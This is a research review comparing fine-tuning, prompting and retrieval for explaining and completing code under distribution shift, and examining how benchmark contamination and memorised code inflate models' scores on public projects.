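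That study doesn't meet the condition of a large input shift either, since the mismatch was mainly in convention. Kumar and colleagues assume that the same rule gives the right answer for training and test inputs. A shift in convention breaks that assumption, and a model can then score lower even though its features are intact.

Feature distortion is a more plausible explanation when pretraining covered the test code well but the fine-tuning set didn't. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on one-sentence descriptions of Python functions and then use it on Java. The pretrained features for Java would probably be good, but fine-tuning could leave them poorly matched to the adjusted later layers. Even then, the mismatch would be partial, because Java and Python share many tokens and pass through the same layers.

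For an in-house language with no public examples, the shift is large, but the pretrained features are probably poor. The experiment with the weaker image model suggests that fine-tuning may help in that case, even on code outside the fine-tuning set. Zero-shot prompting should therefore have its biggest advantage on code that is missing from the fine-tuning data but familiar from pretraining, which is only some of the code we would call unfamiliar.

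An evaluator can get some idea of why the fine-tuned model got worse by asking it for a long explanation or asking specific questions about the code. If its answers are as accurate as the original model's, fine-tuning has probably changed how it writes, and a clearer instruction may be enough. If it makes mistakes about code that the original model interpreted correctly, the training needs to change, for instance by lowering the learning rate or averaging the new weights with the old.

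## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on equal terms

Fine-tuning can make a model perform worse on data unlike its training data, but prompting isn't necessarily safer. The examples in a few-shot prompt are also training data, and they can come from a source unlike the code being explained. Testing whether a model generalises better with its weights unchanged requires giving both methods the same model and the same examples, which many comparisons haven't done.

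*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* describes a comparison in which the prompted model, GPT-3, had 500 times as many weights as the fine-tuned model but saw only a handful of examples, while the fine-tuned model had a full training set. Ghosh and colleagues point to another study that fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, which may be too little to learn the task. They also object to scores that mean different things for the two methods, such as the probability a model gives to the right text, because that probability depends on the prompt as well as on what the model has learned.

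The 2023 code-explanation study by Bhattacharya and colleagues has similar flaws. It used far more examples for fine-tuning than for prompting, and it fine-tuned only the model that performed worst zero-shot.

Some inequality is unavoidable because fine-tuning takes a lot of compute during training, while a few-shot prompt takes extra compute on every use, when the model has to process the examples again. Ghosh and colleagues therefore match the data but not the compute.

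### Conflicting results on text

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets of questions about passages of text. All except the zero-shot models learned the task from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The other 15 datasets drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, news stories and medical articles.

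Zero-shot and few-shot prompting both gave models more effective robustness, the measure used in the CLIP experiments, than ordinary fine-tuning did. The effective robustness of GPT-style models fell when the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune them increased from 16 to 1,024.

The prompted models' scores dropped less from SQuAD to the unfamiliar datasets, but they were no higher on those datasets. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot model by more than ten points on SQuAD and roughly equalled it elsewhere. SQuAD was as new to a zero-shot model as the other 15 datasets, so the model had no advantage there to lose. An evaluator who looks only at the size of the drop will tend to favour zero-shot prompting for this reason alone.

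One exception was SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, where most prompted models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models that wrote their answers with the existing output layer stayed more robust than those given a new one, which fits the theory of feature distortion. Low-rank adapters gave no clear benefit over training all the weights.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* reached a different conclusion by comparing the two methods on models of the same size. It used seven versions of OPT, an open language model, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each version got 16 examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and the team repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

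The shifted test, HANS, detects models that rely on shared words. For example, "The manager thanked the engineer" doesn't follow from "The engineer thanked the manager", although both use the same words. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on HANS, in percentage points, after training on RTE or MNLI, two ordinary datasets.

| Weights in both models | Fine-tuning's lead, trained on RTE | Fine-tuning's lead, trained on MNLI |
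|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

A mismatched comparison would have reversed the result. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-weight model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-weight model by 11 points.

The case for fine-tuning is weaker at the largest size, 30 billion weights. The study concludes that fine-tuning won there too, but the table shows no lead. This discrepancy probably comes from how the team chose among the versions of a model saved during training. For the table, they picked the version that did best on familiar data. Elsewhere they picked the one that did best on HANS itself. Doing the same for a new source would require labelled examples from it, but not many. In a test with the 13-billion-weight model, 50 examples ranked the saved versions almost exactly as the full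 test set did.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues studied a different kind of generalisation in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented people and things, then asked questions that required reversing or combining those facts. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the test, they gave the model the description and asked it to choose among four names.

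Gemini was nearly always right when its prompt contained the whole dataset. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose names it had been trained to produce after other descriptions. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, and prompting still did better than fine-tuning overall.

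Prompting's advantage was much smaller in some tests. When the facts belonged to a larger network of related facts, the fine-tuned model could reverse some of them. When the only fact the training data gave about a category was its parent category, prompting helped very little. Fine-tuning also improved greatly when the team had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the facts and added these to the training data. It then outperformed prompting in many cases.

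These findings plausibly extend to questions that maintainers ask about code, though Lampinen and colleagues didn't test code. For example, a model fine-tuned on code in which `checkout` calls `apply_blue` might be unable to say which function calls `apply_blue`, but could easily answer if the code were in its prompt.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Awadalla and colleagues measured how much performance dropped under shift, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* measured performance on the shifted data itself, and Lampinen and colleagues measured how well models used new facts. None of the studies shows that prompting is generally more accurate than fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs.

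### A test with artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues tried to settle the matter with languages that no model could have seen. They wrote grammars that generate strings of digits or other symbols. In one grammar, a unit called A10 becomes either 3 1 or 1 2 3, A11 becomes 6 5 or 6 4 5, and A12 becomes 9 8 7 or 8 7. Higher rules set the order of the units. The order A10, A12, A11 can produce 3 1 8 7 6 5, but changing the last digit to 6 breaks the rules. Complete strings are longer than this example, but a program can always check whether one is valid.

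The team tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, without instructions, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Some models could not fit all 1,024 strings in a prompt. The team fine-tuned for 50 passes and, for prompting, tried repeating the examples up to 16 times. They used the best result from each method.

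They then checked whether the model preferred valid strings to near-misses. The loss of a string *s* is low when the model finds its tokens likely:

$$\ell(s) = -\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

For a prompted model, the probabilities also depend on the examples in the prompt. The score is the chance that a random valid string *s* has a lower loss than a random invalid string *s′* made by a single edit:

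$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\left[\ell(s) < \ell(s')\right]$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose a prompted model has a loss of 0.8 on both valid strings and near-misses, while a fine-tuned model has a loss of 1.0 on valid strings and 1.2 on near-misses. The prompted model has the lower loss on valid strings, but only the fine-tuned model can distinguish them from near-misses.

Fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting on new strings from the same language. Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families scored from 0.59 (Llama 3) to 0.78 (Qwen). Prompting came close to fine-tuning for a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

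For the out-of-distribution test, the team changed between one and five rules, for example replacing 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. The two methods now performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

That tie is weaker evidence about unfamiliar code than it may seem. Changing a rule changes which strings are valid, so the test resembles a convention shift more than new code explained in the old way. Even a model that had learned the original language perfectly, from a prompt or by fine-tuning, could not know the new rules. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend prompting for different languages, arguing that it preserves the model's general abilities. The evidence on forgetting supports this advice better than the tie does.

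Fine-tuning did better than prompting on the natural-language dataset MNLI, both within the training genres and outside them. This agrees with *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, although Ghosh and colleagues criticise that study for using scores that aren't comparable between methods. The criticism seems too harsh, because the earlier study also tested whether the model prefers a right answer to a wrong one. It counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct word, "Yes" or "No", a higher probability than the other.

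Prompting got much worse when the grammar stayed the same but the digits were replaced with tokens that models had barely seen in pretraining, while fine-tuning held up. This matters for code with unusual names, though the effect may be smaller for a company's own function names, since models usually split these into common fragments.

The experiments leave out much of what programmers use today, including models with more than 13 billion parameters, models trained to follow instructions, and low-rank adapters. They also use fixed learning rates, although the choice of learning rate can strongly affect how well a fine-tuned model generalises.

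Differences in pretraining may explain why prompting depends so much on the model. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to infer a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. Each rule was a vector *w* of ten numbers, and each example paired an input *x* with the output *y* = *w*ᵀ*x*. They trained each model only on vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed direction.

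Below about 120 degrees, the models worked well only on rules like those in training. Above it, they could infer rules pointing in any direction, including directions absent from training. This threshold is high because in ten dimensions, directions within 120 degrees make up about 94% of the total. So a model can learn from examples in its prompt and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of task, even though its weights haven't changed since pretraining.

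### Wrong examples or none

Most of this evidence concerns few-shot prompting, whereas the 2023 claim concerns zero-shot prompting. Even if few-shot prompting beats fine-tuning under some shift, prompting without examples may not. Of the studies above that compare prompting with fine-tuning, only Awadalla and colleagues included zero-shot models as a separate category. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini without the invented facts, but only to confirm that it had to guess.

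For code explanation, comparing unsuitable task data with no task data may be more useful than comparing prompting with fine-tuning. Unsuitable examples, such as the short CoNaLa descriptions in the 2023 study, can teach a prompted or fine-tuned model to write explanations that are too short. A zero-shot model avoids that error, but the length and style of its explanations depend on its instruction and defaults, which may suit the new codebase no better.

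A fair test would compare five conditions on the same model: no examples, suitable examples in the prompt, unsuitable examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on suitable examples, and fine-tuning on unsuitable ones. If zero-shot prompting beat only the two unsuitable conditions, its advantage would come from the choice of data. If it also beat fine-tuning on suitable examples, changing the weights would be a more likely cause. None of the studies above ran all five conditions on code explanation.

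### Fine-tuning on a company's code or retrieving from it

A company with a private codebase can fine-tune a model on it or use retrieval, which searches the code for relevant pieces and adds them to each prompt. The closest comparisons of these two methods test code completion, where the model writes the next piece of code, so they are only indirect evidence about explanation.

In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used more than 160,000 C++ files from Tencent. Six models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights had to predict a line of code from the 20 lines before it. The team used the same 120,000 files for fine-tuning and as the collection to search, and took the test lines from other files.

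| Method | Lines predicted exactly, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Original model | 24.79% |
| Five random pieces of company code in the prompt | 24.16% |
| Definitions of the functions called, in the prompt | 26.99% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.20% |
| Five pieces found by keyword search, in the prompt | 53.76% |
| Fine-tuning and keyword search | 57.43% |

The results depended heavily on the search method. Searching with CodeBERT vectors did no better than picking code at random, while BM25, a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, more than doubled the original score. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025), which also used WeChat code, found that keyword search was strong across models, while search by meaning worked better with more capable models.

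Fine-tuning also lowered the average score on HumanEval, a general programming test, from 44.72% to 33.95%, but hardly affected translation between Java and C#. Fine-tuning took up to 41 hours on eight GPUs, whereas BM25 retrieval took two minutes to prepare. However, retrieval made the prompts longer, which cut the models' speed by 78%.

Finkler, Janssen and colleagues found the opposite at IBM (*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, 2026). They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on a database system in C and C++ and on a Java application for managing buildings and other assets. They then counted the edits needed to turn each model's output into the correct code. When one model, Granite, filled in function-call arguments in the database system, its full output needed an average of 9,560 edits with retrieval and 45 after fine-tuning.

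Nearly all of that gap arises because the models without fine-tuning kept writing long after the missing piece was complete. If we count only the best opening portion of each output, the averages are 82 edits with retrieval and 42 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is still clearly better. On other pieces of code the result was mixed. For the `else` branches of the database system, Granite's output needed 171 edits with retrieval and 189 after fine-tuning.

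The IBM test was also less favorable to retrieval. Finkler and colleagues searched with a general-purpose text model and didn't try BM25. They made sure the right answer never appeared in the training data, which was also the collection they searched, so a model couldn't copy it. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files but don't describe a similar check on individual lines. Retrieval may therefore work better where a company's code is repetitive than where programmers write something new.

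Fine-tuning can help even when the model has already been trained on code of the same general kind. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (*Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, 2025) fine-tuned models on the past code of two open-source organisations, Apache and Spring, and tested them on later changes by 136 developers. Their smallest model improved significantly for 64% of the developers and got significantly worse for only one. It matched a general model about ten times its size. Extra training on unrelated code didn't explain the gain. The study didn't include retrieval.

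Further training also looks promising for rare programming languages. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained further on Pharo, a little-used language. They outscored Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model on the more realistic of the paper's two kinds of test, but the large models did better on the other kind.

If a codebase provides too few examples, a team can generate more from it. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) reports that training on such synthetic data beat every other method tested on unfamiliar codebases. Lampinen and colleagues similarly improved results by writing out inferences before fine-tuning.

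In-house fine-tuning is therefore most likely to be the better choice when a company has a lot of consistent code, needs fast answers from a small model, and wants output in a fixed style without writing long prompts. The case is stronger if the code is in an unusual programming language. Retrieval suits code that changes often, since updating an index is much quicker than retraining. The Tencent results suggest using both if the company can afford it.

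For code explanation, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning also depends on which explanations the company has already written. Training on raw code can teach a model the company's names and libraries, but not how its programmers like to have code explained. The model needs existing explanations to learn that, and a team with only ten good ones would probably do better to put them in the prompt than to fine-tune on them.

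The most useful material to retrieve may also differ between completion and explanation. At Tencent, adding the definitions of called functions raised the completion score by only about two points. Those definitions may help more with explanation, because a model can correctly predict the line `apply_blue(order)` without knowing what `apply_blue` does, but it needs to know that to explain the line reliably.

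## How much of a model's performance comes from having seen the code before

A model can't reliably explain a private function such as `apply_blue` without seeing its definition. It may be able to do so for a function in Django or another famous project, because its pretraining data probably included the code, the manual and years of online discussion. Good zero-shot results under distribution shift may therefore reflect test code that was new to the fine-tuning set but not to the pretraining data. If so, scores on public code will overstate how well a model explains code it has never seen.

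### Near-copies and variety in image models

The same question came up with CLIP, an image model that classified sketches and sculptures well without fine-tuning. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) investigated why CLIP was more accurate under distribution shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict, a property called effective robustness. The study ruled out training set size, the use of captions and the training objective as the source. Training on a different collection of images changed robustness substantially, and the study concluded that the choice of training data mattered most.

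Training data could help a model by including near-copies of the test images, or by being varied enough to teach features that also work on new images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the role of near-copies by removing training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images did. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than comparable models trained on ImageNet, so near-copies alone can't explain CLIP's robustness. Variety is still a plausible cause, because the remaining images may have included plenty of sketches and sculptures.

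On a private codebase, a model loses only the advantage of having seen that exact code before. It can't recall a company's own discount calculation, but it has seen many other calculations, and most private code uses familiar languages and libraries.

### Answering questions without the code

In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model remembers about a codebase from what it learns by reading it. They chose ten well-known Python projects, including Django and the testing tool pytest. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took a topic from a project's documentation, explored the code and wrote a reference answer. An automated check deleted claims that only the documentation could support, and the agent then wrote a question to fit the answer. One of the 528 questions is about how pytest handles failures during cleanup after a test.

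Four models answered every question under three conditions: with no repository, with the code stripped of comments and documentation, and with the full repository. GPT-5.4 graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the table shows the combined score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No repository | Code without documentation | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
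| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

The closed-book score, measured without the repository, reflects what a model remembers or can guess. Reading the code raised the mean by 0.357. Adding the documentation raised it by only 0.007, but a small gain was almost guaranteed because the automated check had removed whatever the code couldn't support. On a separate set of 100 questions that depend on documentation, adding the documentation raised the mean by 0.071. The gain of 0.23 in the paper's abstract also comes from this set.

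A model can earn points on a closed-book test without having memorised the answers, so a score of 0.500 doesn't mean that the models had memorised half of them. Some questions contain part of the answer. For example, one question is why Django splits a tool called `ogrinspect` into a public function and a private generator. A model that has never seen the code can repeat those facts and suggest a plausible reason. The specificity grade also rewards naming particular files and functions, while a separate grade covers whether the claims are true.

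Good writing can raise a closed-book score too. In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 720 questions about 15 Python projects and had a language model mark each answer on five qualities, each out of 20. GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 out of 100 without the code and 70.79 as an agent with access to it, but 33.09 of the 61.41 points came from relevance and clarity. For correctness, GPT-5.1 scored 9.62 without the code and 12.26 with it.

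A model that recalls little about a project can still answer questions about it as well as one that recalls more, when both are given the code. In Zhang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek had the lowest closed-book score but matched Claude on the stripped code. The test covered only four models, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

These tests still don't measure how much memory helps a model that can also read the code. Let *s*(*e*, *r*) be a model's score, where *e* is 1 if it saw the codebase in training and *r* is 1 if it can read the codebase now. Then

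$$\text{gain from reading} = s(1,1) - s(1,0)$$

$$\text{gain from exposure} = s(1,1) - s(0,1)$$

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's score improves when it can read the code. Someone with a private codebase needs *s*(0, 1), the score when the model can read the code but hasn't seen it before. Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with code doesn't give this number, because the model could also get many of the facts it remembers by reading the code. The gain from exposure might be close to zero if reading fully replaces memory, or large if memory helps the model find the relevant code.

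Removing the documentation doesn't make Django unfamiliar either. Zhang and colleagues left the names intact, so a model can still recognise the project, and a name like `validate_email_format` still shows what the function does. They also used a single language model as judge, and no people checked the questions or grades. An automated fact-check found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of the reference answers, but they kept those answers. These weaknesses matter less for a difference as large as 0.357 than for small differences between models.

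### Choosing less famous projects

Another approach is to ask models about projects that probably appear less often in training data. Peng and colleagues took 12 of their projects from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of programming tasks, and three from a newer collection, SWE-bench-Live. Agents averaged 68.59 on the older group and 64.98 on the newer one, and the team suggests that lower exposure may explain the gap. But the older group includes both pylint, where agents scored only 62.01, and Flask, where they scored highest at 75.42. Scores vary so much between projects that three newer ones can't show much about the effect of exposure.

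Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-QA-Pro*, used 260 questions about 26 projects that they describe as "long-tail". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.69 out of 50 without the code and 40.67 with it. Its correctness score rose from 3.34 to 7.34 out of 10.

This large gap partly reflects how the team chose the questions. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions without the code, then discarded those the models answered well. The remaining questions are useful for testing whether an agent can explore a codebase, but low closed-book scores on them don't show that models know little about the projects.

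Some of the 26 projects are also fairly famous, including the plotting library seaborn, which is among the ten that Zhang and colleagues chose as well known. Fame did not predict how well models did. Questions about the popular video downloader yt-dlp were hard, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to settings that affect behaviour across many files. Questions about seaborn were easier because the relevant logic was usually in one place.

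Access to the code helps only if a model can explore it. Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly lower as an agent with access to the code (23.73) than without it (24.32). A low score on an unfamiliar project may therefore come from poor use of search tools and have little to do with the project itself.

### Disguising a familiar project

Researchers can avoid differences in difficulty between projects by making a single project less recognisable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from public Python projects. An agent must change the code to fix each problem, and tests check the result. The task is repair, though it requires understanding the code.

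The team first checked whether models had memorized these problems. Human experts revealed each problem's description to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the problems, such as naming an affected file that the description had not yet mentioned. On more than 18% of the problems, models recalled details of the actual fix or its tests.

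Naming the right file doesn't always mean a model has memorised the problem. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models identified file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Models can presumably guess many paths from common naming conventions or general knowledge of a project. Guessing is a much weaker explanation when a model reproduces the exact lines of a fix.

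Chen and colleagues then disguised the tasks in four ways. They reworded the problem description, replaced the project's own names, reordered functions and classes within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. After the last two changes, they ran the tests to confirm that working features still worked and the bug remained. The table shows the percentage of problems that each agent solved.

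| Change to the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Description reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

The three models lost 6.0 to 11.2 points when the team made all four changes. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, falling from 56.7% to 42.3%. The team tested it on only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall, so its loss may be larger than it would be on the full set.

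Replacing the names caused most of the drop in performance. The team split each name into words and replaced each word with the same substitute throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. This removes a cue that a model may remember, but also some of the code's meaning, because "Query" suggests a request for data and "Ledger" suggests accounting.

Reordering and rewriting kept most names unchanged and lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. These losses are somewhat better evidence that models have memorized how the files look, but the team changed only the files or code involved in the correct fix. The rewritten code may also have been harder to follow.

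### The test on newer problems

Chen and colleagues argue that their changes don't in themselves make the tasks harder. As evidence, they gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that people had reported after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the team made all four changes. They reason that if lost meaning had caused the earlier drop, the model should have done worse here too.

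The sample is too small to settle this. The 95% margin of error for each score is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1727 \times 0.8273}{110}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points either way. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes cost GPT-5.4-mini about 24% of the problems it had been solving. The same proportional loss on the newer set would be four or five problems, or about four points, which could easily disappear in the noise. The margin for the difference between the two runs might be smaller than for two separate samples, since they used the same problems, but it depends on how many problems only one of the runs solved.

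The newer problems may also come from projects that the model already knew. The control rules out memory of the problem and its fix, because both appeared after the model was trained, but not memory of the project's names and layout. A model would have neither kind of memory for a private codebase. If renaming really did no harm on the newer problems, the earlier loss may have come mainly from disrupting the model's memory of specific fixes.

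Input token counts give better support for the team's conclusion. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini used 255% more input tokens on SWE-bench Verified but only 22% more on the newer problems. If the new names were simply harder to understand, we would expect the two increases to be closer. The comparison isn't perfect, since the newer problems were much harder for the model and already required more steps before the changes.

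The results on explanation partly suggest the opposite. The team applied the same changes to 144 questions about three projects, Conan, Reflex and Streamlink. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell only from 72.97 to 72.42. Peng and colleagues, who took the same three projects from SWE-bench-Live, suggest that models may score lower on these projects because of less exposure to them. If so, memory should have helped less there, and lost meaning probably caused at least some of GPT-5.4-mini's drop.

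A cleaner experiment would replace names with equally informative ones, such as `LookupCollection` for `QuerySet`, in both famous and new projects of similar difficulty. If scores fell only on the famous projects, memory would be the more likely cause. If they fell on both, that would suggest that even good replacement names had made the code harder to understand.

### Equivalent code in the training data

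A model may also have seen code that does the same job as the test code but shares little of its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this "soft contamination" in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, covering all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data.

One study found equivalents in the training data for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, and for 76% of the harder problems in a CodeForces test set. For example, one MBPP task is to write a function that flattens nested lists, and the training data contained another function that does this. The usual filters for removing test material look mostly for matching text, and even combined, they removed only 0.57% of the equivalent MBPP pairs and 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs.

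The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new equivalents of half the MBPP problems. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 53.6% on the unseen half, and from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, another Python benchmark. Training on code that was merely similar had little effect. Since practice on equivalent problems also helped with different problems, the gains can't have come only from memorising answers and are closer to a general improvement in programming skill.

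In the paper's most realistic experiment, the team added equivalents at roughly the rate they estimated for real training data, and scores on unseen items rose by 10 to 11 points. The experiment used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that doesn't involve code, so we can't assume a gain of that size for code explanation.

Models seem to recall a particular function much less often than they have seen similar code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, selected training functions with distinctive logic, such as fixed business rules. They gave a model the start of each function and ran its completion on about ten inputs to see whether it behaved like the original. To rule out good guesses, they required a version of the model from before the relevant stage of training to fail the same test.

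Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed the behavioural test even though the model's text differed from the original. Comparing text alone would have missed more than 90% of the functions the test flagged. Functions with many equivalents in the training data were more likely to pass. The overall rates may understate how much models have learned about famous code, partly because some of it also appeared in earlier training. A model can also learn enough about a function to explain it without being able to reproduce it.

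Code summarisation appears to depend less on exact names than some other tasks. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave eight open code models functions in which they had replaced more and more variable names with random ones. They measured the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. The median of these drops was below 0.3 for summarisation in every model, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests.

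Djiré and colleagues interpret small drops as a sign that the models generalise, but acknowledge that a model may have seen some code so often that it still recognises a disguised version. A large drop is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the knowledge to understand the altered code. There is also less room for a drop if the original summaries already differ a lot from the references.

This result is compatible with the larger effect of renaming on agents. A model summarising one function has the whole function in its prompt and can work out much of what a badly named variable does. An agent first has to find the right function among thousands, and it searches largely by name.

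### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to track its most capable models in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons, contamination and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the tasks, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

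We can't tell from the benchmark's retirement how much of earlier scores came from memory, because faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) notes that the benchmark's creators found no relationship between a problem's date and its difficulty, which they took as evidence that contamination had little effect. That evidence doesn't apply well to current models, which came out long after all the problems did.

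Writing new questions about old code only partly solves the problem of models having seen the code before. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes tasks with freshly written instructions, but the reference solutions come from the public history of real projects. It reports much less overlap with those solutions than memorisation would produce, but cautions that this doesn't prove the tasks are uncontaminated. The newly written questions about Django and pytest have the same limitation.

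Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, not yet trained as chat assistants, by giving them a few solved problems and letting them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, including a typo in one of them. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. Across 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong moved ERNIE from first of the four to last.

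Familiarity can mislead a model when a task changes. The same paper reports tests of two agents on 89 coding tasks, before and after small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the modified tasks may have been harder, but the paper also describes an audit in which a Kimi model kept following a remembered rule after the instructions had changed to contradict it. Similarly, a model asked to explain a company's modified copy of a public library could describe the public version instead.

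### Private code and rare languages

The cleanest evidence about code a model has never seen still comes from an experiment by Weyssow and colleagues. They removed certain libraries from a small model's pretraining data, and the model was much worse at predicting calls to those libraries.

In the Tencent experiment, keyword search more than doubled the completion score on private files, which suggests that reading can replace some of what a model would otherwise need to have memorized. But the experiment had no matched set of public files, so it doesn't show how much the score depended on the code being private.

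Models' knowledge of well-known algorithms doesn't transfer fully between programming languages. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked 15 models with 7 to 34 billion weights to write such algorithms in seven languages without any examples. The models passed 41.2% of the tests on average, with large differences between languages. For the same model and algorithm, describing a network as a table of numbers instead of a list of connections could lower the score by more than 10 points.

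All seven languages are widely used, so the results provide little direct evidence about rare ones. There is some evidence from Pharo, where small models with extra training on the language outperformed much larger general models on one kind of coding test. The disadvantage of working in a rare language may be smaller for explanation because the code is in front of the model, except where a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning.

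None of these experiments compares a current model's explanations of private code with its explanations of equally difficult public code. A company could make this comparison using its own code, but it would need to find public code with similar size, structure and quality of names.

### Accuracy and the cost of exploration

Current models seem to get more of their answers about a codebase from reading it than from memory. In Zhang and colleagues' test, scores from memory and guesswork reached 0.500, even on some of the best-known Python projects, and reading the code raised the mean to 0.857. When Chen and colleagues disguised Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, agents' scores on questions about them fell by about 0.5 to 5 points out of 100. Familiarity may help more when an agent has to repair code, where the losses ranged from 6.0 to 14.4 points.

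Those losses are only rough estimates of how much exposure contributes. They may be too high because the new names were less meaningful, or too low because an agent could still recognise a project from its structure. The estimates also come from agents that can search a repository. A model that sees only one function can't look up what is missing, so it probably depends more on memory.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show much of the effect of unfamiliarity. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only 0.55 points on the disguised question-answering projects, but it took 43% more actions and read 59% more input tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise increased its input tokens from about 1.05 million to 3.70 million per problem. Chen and colleagues found that more than 80% of the extra actions on that benchmark were for finding and examining code, and the rest were for editing and testing it.

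In one Django problem, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones. It produced the same fix both times, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two runs. Under a 60-step limit like the one Zhang and colleagues set for their agents, the second run would have failed.

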